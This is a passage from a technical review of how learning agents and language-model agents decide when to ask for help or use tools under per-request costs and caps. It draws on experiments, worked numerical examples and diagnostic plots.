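If an agent beside a trap ends with a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the variance of its reward is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. If it is certain to succeed, the variance is 0. After training, the agent asks for help whenever the variance is at or above a threshold, so changing the threshold changes the number of requests without retraining.

Singi and colleagues compared HULA with agents trained at a range of per-request costs. Two of their three grid worlds had slippery floors, where the agent made its chosen move 45% of the time and a random move otherwise. The expert's moves always worked. In the third world, the agent saw only the 5 × 5 squares around it, and some places looked identical.

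In the world with traps, the two methods earned similar rewards for the same number of expert calls. In the world with a risky shortcut, the agents trained with a cost earned more. They had learned that help would be available, so they headed for the shortcut and asked there, whereas HULA had learned to navigate without help and went around it. In the third world, HULA did better with more than two and up to eight calls, and the methods did about equally well with more than eight.

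The shortcut result shows that an agent trained without the helper can't plan a route that depends on help. Variance is also only a stand-in for the gain from help, because an agent that is certain to fail alone has zero variance even if one instruction would let it succeed.

In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) tested a related rule, under which the agent asks for help when its uncertainty about the value of its moves exceeds a threshold. The agent did worse with this rule than when it never asked. The threshold was so low that the agent asked in nearly every state, and the adviser, a small language model, often gave poor moves. A designer therefore can't reuse an uncertainty threshold on a new task without checking how often it triggers. The result doesn't refute HULA, because Singi and colleagues used a perfect expert and varied the threshold.

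### Targets that no cost can reach

In the shortcut world, no cost that Singi and colleagues tried produced an agent that finished the task with two expert calls, although HULA did so. A finer search might have found such a cost, or there may not have been one.

Suppose an agent has only three policies worth considering. They make 0, 2 and 5 requests and succeed 50%, 65% and 95% of the time. Their scores after subtracting the cost are:

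| Requests | Success | Score at cost 0.05 | Score at cost 0.09 | Score at cost 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 65% | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 95% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The best policy makes five requests when the per-request cost is below 0.09 and none when it is above. At exactly 0.09 those two policies tie, and the policy with two requests is still 0.03 behind. No cost makes two requests the best choice, so even a perfect search will jump from five requests to none.

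No cost selects the middle policy, because the first two requests add 7.5 points each and the next three add 10 points each. Any cost low enough to justify the first two also justifies the rest. If the middle policy succeeded 72% of the time instead, the first two requests would add 11 points each and the last three about 7.7 each. Any cost between 0.077 and 0.11 would then select it. Varying the cost can therefore produce every available number of requests only if additional requests bring diminishing returns.

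*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes the general case. If each policy is a point on a graph of success against requests, fixed weights can pick out only the points on the outer boundary, called the *convex hull*. *The Operable Pareto Front* (2026) contains a short proof that for a point inside this boundary, every choice of weights gives some other point a higher score. In an experiment in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), a learner that tried 11 weightings still failed to recover the full set of trade-offs in a small test problem.

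The designer can still get an average of two requests by having the agent use the five-request policy in 40% of episodes and never ask in the other 60%, since 0.4 × 5 = 2. The agent then succeeds in 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 50% = 68% of episodes, three percentage points more than with the policy that always makes two requests.

Randomly mixing two fixed policies is the right way to meet an average budget. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) proves, for the different problem of deciding when sensors should transmit, that the best policy under average limits is either one fixed policy or a random mixture of two.

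This mixture may not be what the user meant by "about two", though, because no episode has two requests. In a random 40% of episodes the helper has to answer five, and in the rest the agent gets no help and fails half the time. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) notes that in fields such as medical decision-making, people often prefer a worse policy that doesn't randomise. With a cap of two, the agent could use the middle policy every time, but it would lose those three points.

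A gap like this could explain the missing agent in the shortcut world. If the shortcut is dangerous along its whole length, the agent may need help with several moves to cross safely, and help with only two may achieve little. Singi and colleagues suggest instead that a high penalty changes the reward so much that the agent has trouble learning the task at all.

The published results don't settle what causes the gap, but a designer with the same problem could check by plotting reward against expert calls and drawing a straight line between the agents on either side of the gap. If a known policy with two calls lies below the line, no cost will select it. If it lies above, some cost should select it, and the fault is in the training or in too coarse a sweep.

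### Adjusting the cost during training

Instead of training one agent per cost, a designer can let the cost move while a single agent trains. Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, did this with a seven-billion-parameter coding model that could ask about programming tasks with missing, ambiguous or contradictory instructions. After each batch of 32 episodes, the program updates the cost:

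new cost = old cost + 0.1 × (average questions − target)

If the target is 0.5 and the agent averaged 0.9 questions, the cost rises by 0.04. If the agent averages fewer questions than the target, the cost falls, though never below zero. The program counts each distinct question, so the agent can't avoid the cost by putting several in one message.

Each run had 80 rounds and took about 11 hours on two graphics processors. Before training, the model asked 0.86 questions per task and its programs passed 69.0% of the tests on average. After training, the results on new tasks were:

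| Target | Questions per task | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (two runs) | about 0.45 | 68.3% and 71.9% |
| 0.75 (two runs) | 0.72 and 0.78 | 74.8% and 76.1% |
| 1.0 (two runs) | 0.86 and 1.07 | 77.8% and 76.4% |

These results are close to the targets, and much closer than Min and colleagues' predictions at low costs. At targets of 1.5 and 2, the cost stayed near zero because the agents would have asked fewer questions than that anyway. Those agents also wrote better programs than the untrained model, so part of the improvement in the table comes from extra practice at coding.

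Training worked poorly with low targets. With a target of 0.25, the agent asked 0.42 questions per task on new tasks and did worse than the untrained model. It had averaged exactly 0.25 on the 52 tasks used to choose a version of the agent. Rajput and Vogelstein had picked the best-scoring version that met the target on those tasks, and with so few tasks, this tends to favour versions that met it by luck. The agent also chose partly at random in training, when the cost was adjusting, but always took its most likely option in the test.

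The run with a target of zero questions never reached it. With that target, the update can only raise the cost, because the average number of questions can't be negative. Removing the option to ask is a simpler way to get no questions.

An impossible target can do worse damage. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that was required never to touch the ground, which was impossible. The penalty kept growing, and the agent's performance collapsed. Rescaling the penalties kept them bounded and prevented the instability. Rajput and Vogelstein limit their cost to 10 and also rescale the learning signal. After rescaling, a learned cost of 0.1 no longer means that a question must raise success by 10 points, so the number can't be reused elsewhere as an exchange rate between questions and success.

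The method also works outside question-asking. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) adjusts the cost in the same way in a system that decides when an AI judge should use extra computation for reasoning. The cost rises when the budget is tight and falls towards zero when it is loose. If one agent serves users with different limits, the budget needs to be defined carefully. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* that with a pooled average, the agent can exceed tight budgets and make up for it by staying under generous ones.

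Some designers avoid a moving cost. In *Learning to Ask*, Kim, Li and Lee (2026) set an average budget for calls to a paid model, but they argue that learning whether to ask and what to ask under a moving cost can be unstable. Instead, they let their small model attempt each training problem 16 times alone, then reward it for asking on problems it solved at most 12 times and for not asking on the others. Changing this cut-off changes how often the model asks.

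Adjusting the cost during training doesn't remove the gap in the three-policy example. The cost will hover around 0.09 while the agent switches between five requests and none. When training stops, the designer is left with whichever of those two policies the agent had at that moment, and neither averages two requests.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same failure with a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a point between them. A policy that tosses a coin at every step meets the requirement. But any fixed set of rewards either favours a policy that neglects a region or scores good and bad policies equally, so the rewards don't steer training towards the right one.

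They solve this by continuing to adjust the cost after training, using an agent that has learned how to behave at every cost. In the three-policy example, suppose the cost starts at 0.0885. After each episode, it rises by 0.001 for each request above two or falls by 0.001 for each request below two. The agent makes five requests in the first episode, so the cost rises to 0.0915. It makes none in the second, so the cost falls to 0.0895. The next three episodes have five, none and none, which returns the cost to 0.0885. The agent has then made ten requests in five episodes, an average of two.

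Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this method meets the limits in the long run with a reward close to the best possible. Like the random mixture, it has the drawback that the helper gets five requests in some episodes and none in others. The agent's behaviour also depends on earlier tasks, so a user may get no help just because the previous task was demanding.

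## Whether agents spend help early or save it

Two agents that average two requests per task can make them at very different times. One may ask for directions before taking a step, while the other asks only once it is lost. Either approach can be right, depending on the task.

### When each pattern makes sense

Asking for help early makes sense when mistakes are hard to undo. Suppose a robot has 25 steps to reach a target 15 moves away, and it sets off down the wrong corridor. Each wrong move uses two steps, one out and one back, so the robot can recover from at most five. After a sixth, even perfect directions come too late. Asking early also helps when the agent has other work to do while it waits for an answer, as Wang and colleagues show.

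Saving requests helps when the agent may need help more later. A robot that starts in a long hallway with one exit gains little from directions there, but may badly need them where the hallway ends. Under a cap, however, a request left unused at the end adds nothing to the task reward, so the agent should become more willing to ask as its steps run out. A per-request cost doesn't create this pressure, because the agent avoids the cost by not asking.

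When every step is alike, a good capped agent spreads its requests almost evenly. The table shows this for the earlier example with five steps, two requests and gains between 0 and 1, where the best rule uses a moving threshold:

| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule | 21% | 21% | 20% | 19% | 19% | 1.41 |
| Fixed threshold of 0.46 | 29% | 29% | 21% | 13% | 7% | 1.34 |
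| Ask at once | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Ask at random steps | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1.00 |
| Ask at the last two steps | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

The percentages are each step's share of all requests. The best rule and the random rule spread their requests across the steps in almost the same way, but the best rule gains 41% more because it picks better moments. The fixed threshold makes 59% of its requests in the first two steps and still does nearly as well as the best rule. Whether an agent asks early or evenly therefore doesn't prove that its judgement is good or bad.

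### A capped robot that asks early

Nguyen and colleagues plotted when their towel-finding robot asked for help. It made more than half of its requests in the first 20% of steps, and it asked early even more often in new buildings than in familiar ones. They also trained robots that asked at fixed or random times, with the same cap:

| When the robot asks | Success, new buildings | Right room, new buildings | Success, training buildings | Right room, training buildings |
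|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.4% | 14.3% | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| At once | 20.0% | 30.2% | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| At random steps | 25.1% | 33.7% | 43.0% | 54.6% |
| When the learned policy decides | 34.5% | 44.5% | 52.1% | 64.8% |

Asking for help right away did worse than asking at random steps, except at finding the right type of room in the training buildings. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the robot had already learned routes to those rooms while looking for other objects. Early directions are especially useful there because once the robot's first few moves match a route it remembers, it can do the rest from memory, which it can't do in a new building.

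But the comparison is probably unfair to early asking. The ask-at-once robot asks at every step until its requests run out, and the training procedure lets it ask while it is still following directions. Each new set of directions replaces the old one. If the robot asks at steps 1, 2 and 3, it gets directions for moves 1–4, 2–5 and 3–6, so three requests cover six steps instead of twelve. In a 25-step episode with two or three requests, asking at consecutive steps covers 5.5 steps on average, while asking at random covers about 8.5. A fairer early baseline would ask at steps 1, 5 and 9.

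Each robot also used the same help timing in training and testing, so the navigation networks differed. Part of the five-point gap in new buildings may come from what those networks learned about walking.

### Why it asks early

The teacher's rules, the cap and early confusion could each produce this pattern.

The rules are clearly part of the reason. Early in a long episode, four of the five can hardly apply. The robot can't have been stuck for nine steps, it has far more steps than requests left, and it is at least five moves from the target. It can be more than eight metres off the route only after at least two wrong forward moves, because neighbouring viewpoints are less than five metres apart. Nearly all the early labels must therefore come from the remaining rule, under which a confused robot should ask however many requests remain.

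The cap would produce the same pattern even if the robot were no more confused at the start than later. With 25 steps and two or three requests, a robot that asks at a random 30% of steps until its requests run out would make 56% of its requests in the first five steps, because it would often have none left afterwards. Without a cap, it would make 20% of its requests in those steps.

Early confusion is also a plausible explanation. The robot starts facing a random direction and has no map, so its first turn is close to a guess. The extra early requests in new buildings fit this explanation, but they also fit a robot that is more confused throughout and runs out of requests sooner.

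Several changes to the experiment would help separate these causes:

- After the requests run out, the software could keep recording when the robot tries to ask, without answering. If the rate stays level, the cap explains the early peak. If it falls, the robot needs less help later on.
- Every episode could begin with four free moves of directions. If confusion at the start causes the peak, most of it should disappear. If the robot is simply quick to ask, the peak should move to the fifth step.
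- A new teacher could demand more confusion before asking when few requests remain for many steps. If the peak shrinks under the same cap, the old labels were at least partly responsible.

None of these would show whether asking early is a mistake. To test that, the researchers could freeze one navigation network, allow a single request at step 1, 5, 10 or 15, and compare success rates. This would directly measure how the gain from help changes over an episode.

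### A robot that searches first

Singh and colleagues trained their Ask4Help policy with a cost, and they argue that a good policy asks only after the robot has searched thoroughly and can't find the object alone. They use this to explain why help raised success on the full test set from 52.4% to 86.2% but raised path efficiency only from 24.7% to 32.8%. For a success, path efficiency is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, and a failure counts as 0.

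The numbers support the argument. If help left the efficiency of the other episodes unchanged, the extra successes had an average efficiency of 8.1/33.8, or about 24%, which corresponds to a route roughly four times as long as necessary. With the randomly moving robot, which relied on the helper from the start, successes averaged about 89% efficiency. However, the evidence for late asking comes from path lengths, and there is no plot of when the requests came.

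The reward may explain late asking better than the per-request cost does. It penalizes the helper's steps but not the robot's, so the robot can search without penalty as long as enough time remains for the helper to finish. Searching might also make the request unnecessary. A designer who wants the object quickly should penalize the robot's time as well, which should lead to earlier requests.

To test whether the policy needed learning at all, Singh and colleagues also tried fixed schedules. The robot acted alone for M steps, the planner took over for N steps, and then the episode ended. Success rates were:

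| Helped steps (N) | M = 10 | M = 20 | M = 30 | M = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.8% | 28.2% | 30.7% | 33.7% |
| 20 | 46.2% | 48.7% | 49.3% | 50.1% |
| 30 | 66.2% | 68.7% | 68.5% | 68.2% |
| 40 | 82.3% | 72.7% | 81.4% | 80.9% |

The learned policy succeeded 86.3% of the time, averaging 17 steps with help and 157 without. The schedules with 20 helped steps succeeded only about half the time, so the policy used its help better.

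The schedules are a weak test of timing, though. The longest lasts 80 steps, less than half the learned policy's average episode, and each one stops the planner after a fixed number of steps even if the robot is about to reach the object. Adding steps of help affected success far more than changing their timing. With ten steps of help, a longer wait raised success from 23.8% to 33.7%, but it also gave the robot 30 more steps to find the object on its own. A better baseline would keep the episode length fixed and compare the same block of help at the start, middle and end.

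In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues allowed the robot help on at most 20 steps per episode, in both training and testing. The learned policy succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule that asked whenever the robot was unsure of its next move. That rule can use up the allowance early in an episode, which might explain the difference, but the timing of its requests is unknown.

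### Hints for a learner

Older research examines when a teacher should give a limited number of hints to a program that is still learning. *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) studied this in Pac-Man and in Mountain Car, a game in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The teacher could suggest up to 1,000 moves in Pac-Man, about half the number in one well-played game, and up to 100 in Mountain Car.

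*Early advising* gives a hint at every step until none remain. *Importance advising* saves hints for situations where the choice of move matters. The teacher measures importance as:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the teacher expects after taking action a in situation s. If the best move in Pac-Man leads to 900 more points and the worst to 400, the importance is 500. If every move leads to about the same score, the importance is near zero, and a hint would be wasted.

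When the learner had a simple description of the game, early advising helped a lot and importance advising helped slightly more. With a richer description, early advising was no better than giving no hints, but importance advising made a detectable difference. These results slightly overstate the benefit of importance advising, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten importance thresholds for each teacher-learner pair and reported the best.

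Even in a critical situation, help may add little because the learner may already know the right move. Learners usually learned even faster when they announced their moves in advance and the teacher corrected only important mistakes. Similarly, a dangerous moment is a good time for an agent to ask for help only if the agent would otherwise make a mistake.

The best teachers of simple learners gave most of their hints within ten games. For the richer learner with a matching teacher, the best versions spread their hints over 20 games with importance advising and 100 with mistake correction, which is still early in a training run of 1,000 games. Early hints are more valuable because a learner uses what it learns in every later game. The towel robot doesn't learn from directions after training, so these results support choosing important moments more than they support asking early.

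### Budgets that language models leave unspent

Recent measurements for language-model agents mostly concern web searches and other tool calls, where the helper is a program. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave two Gemini models hard-to-find facts to look up, with separate caps on searches and page visits. Hardly any runs came near the cap on page visits, but searches varied:

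| Model | Cap on searches | Average searches | Runs that reached the cap | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 13.8 | 9.2% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 14.2 | 0% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 22.8 | 42.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 29.9 | 2.6% | 10.0% |

With a cap of 100 searches, the Pro model left 86% of them unused and still got seven in eight questions wrong. It often stopped because it concluded that it had an answer or was stuck. With a cap of 30, the Flash model used all its searches in over 40% of its attempts. The same cap can therefore restrict one model more than another.

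Liu and colleagues then showed the agents how many calls they had used and how many remained, along with brief advice on how to search at each budget level. With a cap of 100, the Pro model's accuracy rose to 14.6%. A coding agent with a cap of 50 tool calls improved much more, from solving 36.8% of its tasks to 55.4%. It made about 46 calls either way, so the extra successes must have come from using the calls differently. Because the agents got the advice and the counter together, the counter may not account for all of the improvement.

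Leaving part of a budget unspent is often harmless. *Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (2026) describes an agent that searches stored records for up to 20 rounds, stopping when it judges that it has enough evidence. On three of four benchmarks, it stopped within five rounds on at least 82.8% of questions and used all 20 rounds on at most 4.7%.

Some designers reward agents for saving help. Sun and colleagues gave their search agent extra reward for answering correctly with searches left over, so unused searches had value at the end, unlike under an ordinary cap. To check whether this did harm, they compared the agent with one trained without the extra reward, giving each a cap of five searches. On only 0.33% of questions did the agent trained to save stop early and answer wrongly while the other answered correctly. It answered correctly on 3.32% of questions that the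 other agent got wrong.

Unspent questions to people are harder to interpret, since an agent may not know what it is missing. In Zhang and colleagues' shopping tasks, the simulated customer held back about seven requirements, and agents with no cap on questions uncovered only 31% of them. The extra questions agents asked without a cap, compared with a cap of three, earned about half as much reward per unit of the user's attention as questions did on average, but that lower return doesn't necessarily mean the agents had asked enough.

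### Forecasting the need for help

An agent has to predict how much trouble lies ahead to save a request sensibly. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can make such forecasts about their own work. They recorded complete runs of five models on box-pushing puzzles, web-style searches, software repairs and warehouse management. They then replayed each run up to every turn and asked the same model how much more of a resource, such as tokens, money or time, it would need. The model had to give a range or declare the task impossible within the budget.

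The forecasts were usually too optimistic. In 17 of the 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining need more often than they overestimated it, at every stage of the run. The models also recognised failure late. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and that share fell sharply only in the last fifth. A model's success at a task correlated only weakly with how well it forecast (about 0.35).

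This optimism could make agents ask for help earlier or later. An agent that predicts an easy finish has little reason to save a request, which favours asking now. But it also predicts that it can manage the current step alone, which favours waiting. The late recognition of failure is more worrying, because such an agent may wait until help can no longer rescue the task. Lin and colleagues measured forecasts of resources, not requests for help, so their study doesn't directly test either effect on asking.

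Training improved forecasts of whether a task was still feasible much more than forecasts of the remaining need. On the box-pushing puzzles, a small model's accuracy at judging feasibility rose from 25.5% to about 90%, but its ranges contained the true remaining need only 47% of the time, even after further training. Trained forecasters kept only 17–36% of their score when Lin and colleagues moved them to a different task, so a designer should train and test forecasts on the task the agent will do.

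Even imperfect warnings were useful. Stopping a run as soon as the model labeled it impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. An agent with requests left could ask for help instead of stopping, but it would need the warning earlier than these models produced it.

### A plot for diagnosing timing

A designer can check when an agent asks for help by recording, at every step, how many steps and requests remain and whether the agent asks. The simplest plot shows the share of all requests that fall in each fifth of the permitted steps. Using fifths of the steps the agent took instead would make an early request look late if the agent succeeded quickly.

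This plot doesn't distinguish an agent that asks too readily from one that has run out of requests. A second plot should therefore show the proportion of episodes in which the agent asks at each step, counting only episodes that are still running with at least one request left. It should have a separate line for each number of requests remaining. The robot that asks at random 30% of the time produces a steep downward slope in the first plot but a flat line at 30% in the second.

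Under a cap, the proportion of episodes in which the agent asks, counting only those where it still can, should normally rise towards the end. In the five-step example, the best rule gives 42%, 42%, 46%, 58% and 100%. Asking at random steps gives almost the same sequence (40%, 40%, 44%, 57% and 100%), so the designer also needs to compare success rates. This means running the same trained agent with its requests moved to random steps and to the start, spaced so that the answers don't overlap, while keeping the number of requests in each episode the same.

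| Pattern | What to look for | How to check that it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Early spending | The agent asks just as readily with one request left as with three, and often runs out | Failures follow soon after the last request, and random timing does as well or better |
| Hoarding | The agent rarely asks, and failed episodes end with requests unused | Forcing a request earlier raises success |
| Last-minute spending | The agent seldom asks until the final steps, then uses everything | The late requests add little success, or the answers need more steps than remain |

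For language-model agents, *LHAW* (2026), which studies long tasks with missing information, defines two of these faults. In an "upfront question dump", the agent asks at least three questions, all in the first 10% of its run, without exploring first. In "late clarification", it asks after the point where it needed the answer. A high rate of question dumps suggests early spending. Late clarification could come from hoarding help or from failing to notice the missing information, and the agent's reasoning before the question may show which.

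Plots of help use should separate successful episodes from failed ones. An agent that finds a towel in six steps with two requests left did nothing wrong by saving them, but one that stops in the wrong room with two requests left should have asked for help.

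## When the cap or the cost changes after training

An agent may face a different cap or per-request cost from the one it trained with. A user may allow one question per task instead of two, or a support team may lose staff, so that each request costs more. Tasks can also be longer or harder than those in training, and sometimes nobody is there to answer. Training with a cap prepares an agent for different changes than training with a per-request cost does.

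### Four changes in the five-step example

In the earlier example, an episode has five steps and the gain from help at each step is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose one agent trained with a cap of two requests and another with a cost of 0.6 per request. The table shows how much each agent earns under the new conditions if it keeps behaving as it was trained to, and the most it could earn under those conditions. All amounts are after subtracting any request costs.

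| Change | Agent trained with | Carries on as trained | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cap of two replaces the cost | Cost of 0.6 | 1.268 | 1.409 |
| The cap falls to one | Cap of two | 0.728 | 0.775 |
| The cap rises to three | Cap of two | 1.409 | 1.909 |
| The cost falls to 0.2 | Cost of 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| The cost rises to 0.8 | Cost of 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| A cost of 0.6 joins the cap | Cap of two | 0.209 | 0.334 |
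| Ten steps instead of five | Cost of 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Ten steps instead of five | Cap of two | 1.409 | 1.636 |
| All gains between 0.5 and 1 | Cap of two | 1.606 | 1.705 |

Without a cap, the agent trained at a cost of 0.6 per request makes one request in 25.9% of episodes and two or more in 66.3%, and each request gains 0.8 on average. If software limits it to two requests per episode, it averages 0.259 + 2 × 0.663 = 1.585 requests and gains 1.585 × 0.8 = 1.268. The cap blocks requests in episodes with many large gains, but the agent doesn't ask more readily in the others, so it leaves at least one request unused in about a third of all episodes. A designer who adds a cap to such an agent should therefore lower its cost per request if possible. At 0.46, the best fixed threshold under this cap, the agent would gain 1.342.

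The agent trained with a cap of two has practised with one request left, since that is what remains whenever it uses its first. If it can see how many requests it has left, a lower cap is mostly familiar. The figure of 0.728 is for an agent that doesn't notice the change and keeps its old thresholds. A higher cap is less familiar because the agent has never had three requests left, and in the table it stops asking after two.

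Suppose the cost per request falls from 0.6 to 0.2 after training. The best agent for the new cost asks four times per episode on average and gains 0.6 per request, for a net gain of 4 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 1.6. An agent that still acts as if the cost were 0.6 asks twice on average, and its net gain is 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2. In this example, the loss per step is half the square of the difference between the two costs, which comes to 5 × 0.4²/2 = 0.4 over the five-step episode. A difference of only 0.1 would lose 0.025, so a designer can ignore small changes in cost.

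The capped agent never learned to weigh the cost of a request. If requests start to carry a cost after training, it still uses up its leftover requests at the end, even for gains well below 0.6.

**Longer or harder tasks.** When the episode doubles to ten steps, the agent trained with a cost asks four times on average instead of twice. That is still the best policy if a request really costs 0.6. If the designer chose 0.6 only to get an average of two requests, the helper now has twice the work, and the cost would have to rise to 0.8 to bring the average back to two.

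The capped agent still makes two requests, but it may use them badly. If it counts steps from the start, it treats the fifth step as the last and has no requests left for the second half. If it knows how many steps remain, it should raise its opening threshold from 0.579 to 0.757.

Harder tasks have a similar effect. If every gain lies between 0.5 and 1, the agent with a cost again asks four times, but now in five steps. The capped agent asks at the first step 84% of the time instead of 42%, because most gains now exceed its old threshold. A sudden rise in early requests can therefore be a sign that tasks have become harder than in training.

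**An absent helper.** Suppose half of all requests get no answer but still count towards the cap. Asking now and saving the request both lose half their value, so the capped agent's thresholds remain optimal, although its total gain halves to 0.705. But if a cost of 0.6 applies to every attempt, no request is worthwhile, because even the largest gain is worth only 0.5 on average. An agent that keeps its old rule gains 0.8, incurs costs of 1.2 and ends with −0.4. If the cost applies only to answered requests, the old rule is still the best one.

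### Letting the user set the cost

Training builds a per-request cost into the policy, so a user can't normally change it afterwards. Singi and colleagues' adjustable uncertainty threshold avoids this problem, but each new threshold still needs its own test. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which describes a robot that either acts or asks an expert, points out that changing the threshold changes everything the robot does next. The robot's results therefore may not improve steadily as it asks for help more often.

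Another approach is to train the agent with many costs and tell it which one applies. Singh and colleagues trained their Ask4Help policy with a failure penalty chosen uniformly at random from the whole numbers 1 to 30 at the start of each episode and kept fixed throughout it. Each penalty had its own list of 12 numbers, which the asking network received along with the robot's memory. Training adjusted these lists, so the network learned to ask more when it received the list for a high penalty.

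After training, the user picks a setting from 1 to 30. Since only the ratio of the two penalties matters, a user who minds interruptions twice as much as usual can halve the penalty for failure from 10 to 5.

Singh and colleagues could produce a range of behaviour with this one policy. At one setting, the helper took only 4% of the steps, but success was 16 percentage points higher than without help. At every level of help they tested, the policy succeeded more often than random requests or the check on the robot's uncertainty. They didn't compare it with policies trained separately for each penalty, so it isn't clear whether sharing one network lowers success.

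The user is also limited to the penalties used in training, because training learns a separate list for each one. There is no list for 12.5 or 31. And since the penalty never changed during an episode, the policy wasn't trained for a user who becomes busy halfway through. The separate test with at most 20 helped steps doesn't show how the policy handles a changed limit either, because the limit was the same in training and testing.

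### Writing the cost into the instructions

A language model can read any number, including one it never trained with. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, used this to train an assistant that answers ambiguous questions. Asked how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, for example, the assistant can guess whether the user means the men's or women's team, answer for both, or ask. The reward is:

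accuracy − α × clarifying questions − β × words in the answer

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, so with α at 20, a question has to raise accuracy by more than 20 points to be worth asking. The assistant's instructions give the values of α and β. In training, α was 0, 2 or 20 and β was 0.1, 0.7 or 5.

For each user question, the program simulated many conversations at different costs, with another model playing the user. It then found the course of action that earned the most on average across the question's possible meanings, and trained the assistant on the best conversations that had followed that course. It used an average because a lucky guess can earn more than a sensible question in a single conversation. The researchers repeated the process three times.

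The table shows how often the trained assistant, a version of Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, asked a clarifying question. The two Gemini models had the same costs in their instructions but no training with them:

| Cost per question (α) | Trained Gemma 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.8% | 23.6% | 33.9% |
| 2 | 42.7% | 34.2% | 29.8% |
| 20 | 18.3% | 49.6% | 22.4% |

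Gemini 2.5 Flash asked twice as often when the cost per question rose. Gemini 3 Flash correctly asked less often as the cost rose, and later models may do better, but anyone who writes a cost into a prompt should check that the model does at least this.

The trained assistant asked only about half the time even when questions were free. That may be sensible, since a needless question can make the answer worse. On unambiguous questions about financial documents, the untrained model scored 71.5 when it answered directly and 68.9 when it had to ask something first.

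Berant and colleagues also tested the assistant on costs that weren't used in training. At each new cost, its rate of asking was between the rates at the neighbouring trained costs, and it asked steadily less often as the cost rose. This is good evidence that the assistant can generalise to costs between those it was trained on, at least in how often it asks.

It is less certain that the assistant drops the right questions. Berant and colleagues tested this by raising α from 0 to 20, both values used in training. When the increase changed whether asking was the best choice, the assistant switched correctly in 45% of cases on general-knowledge questions and 62% on financial ones. The assistant can therefore ask at a sensible overall rate and still ask about the wrong things. It could ask only one question per conversation, so the experiment doesn't test how it would spread several.

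### What one fixed cap can do

Evidence from a different kind of limit suggests that raising a cap after training can be harmful, even though the agent can always ignore the extra allowance. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, trained small language models to solve mathematics problems with a fixed cap on the length of each answer. An answer that reached the cap unfinished received no reward.

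After training with a cap of about 4,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-4B had a solve rate on competition problems 34.8 percentage points higher than the original model's at the same cap. When both could use about 64,000 tokens, its solve rate was 30.2 points lower. The trained model wrote about 5,000 tokens on average, while the original wrote about 27,000. Making the trained model continue didn't help, so stopping early doesn't fully explain its lower solve rate.

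The damage was greater when the model hit the cap more often during training. With a cap of about 8,000 tokens, the model trained on hard problems scored 22.3 points below the original at the largest allowance. The model trained on easier problems, which rarely needed that many tokens, scored 6.8 points below the original, but it also improved less at the training cap.

An agent trained with a cap of two requests could similarly learn to work in ways that a third request doesn't improve. This may be less likely with help requests than with extra tokens, because a helper supplies information the agent doesn't have, while extra tokens give a model only more of its own reasoning. Still, a designer who expects to raise the cap later has good reason to include higher caps in training.

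### Training one agent for several caps

In *One Policy, Any Budget*, Sun and colleagues trained their search agents with caps from one to five. For the first 100 of 500 training steps, the cap fell from five to one, with 20 steps at each level. The agent had its running count of searches only during this phase, along with instructions to consider whether another search was worthwhile. For the other 400 steps, the program drew the cap at random:

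chance of cap b = 0.6/5 + 0.4 × (shortfall at b / sum of shortfalls)

The shortfall is the agent's accuracy at its best cap minus its recent accuracy at the cap in question. Every cap comes up at least 12% of the time, and the ones with the largest shortfalls come up more often. In one model's training, almost 30% of episodes soon had a cap of one. When Sun and colleagues drew all caps equally often instead, the agent did worse at low caps.

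They compared their agents with others trained to search without varying caps, and with untrained models that had a running count of their searches, as in Liu and colleagues' work. The table shows average accuracy over seven sets of questions with a cap of five:

| Base model | Trained on varying caps | Best other method | Running count, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.1% | 40.3% | 22.7% |
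| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.8% | 42.4% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.7% | 38.3% | 20.4% |

Training one agent for all five caps took 328 GPU-hours, about the same as one run of the other trained methods.

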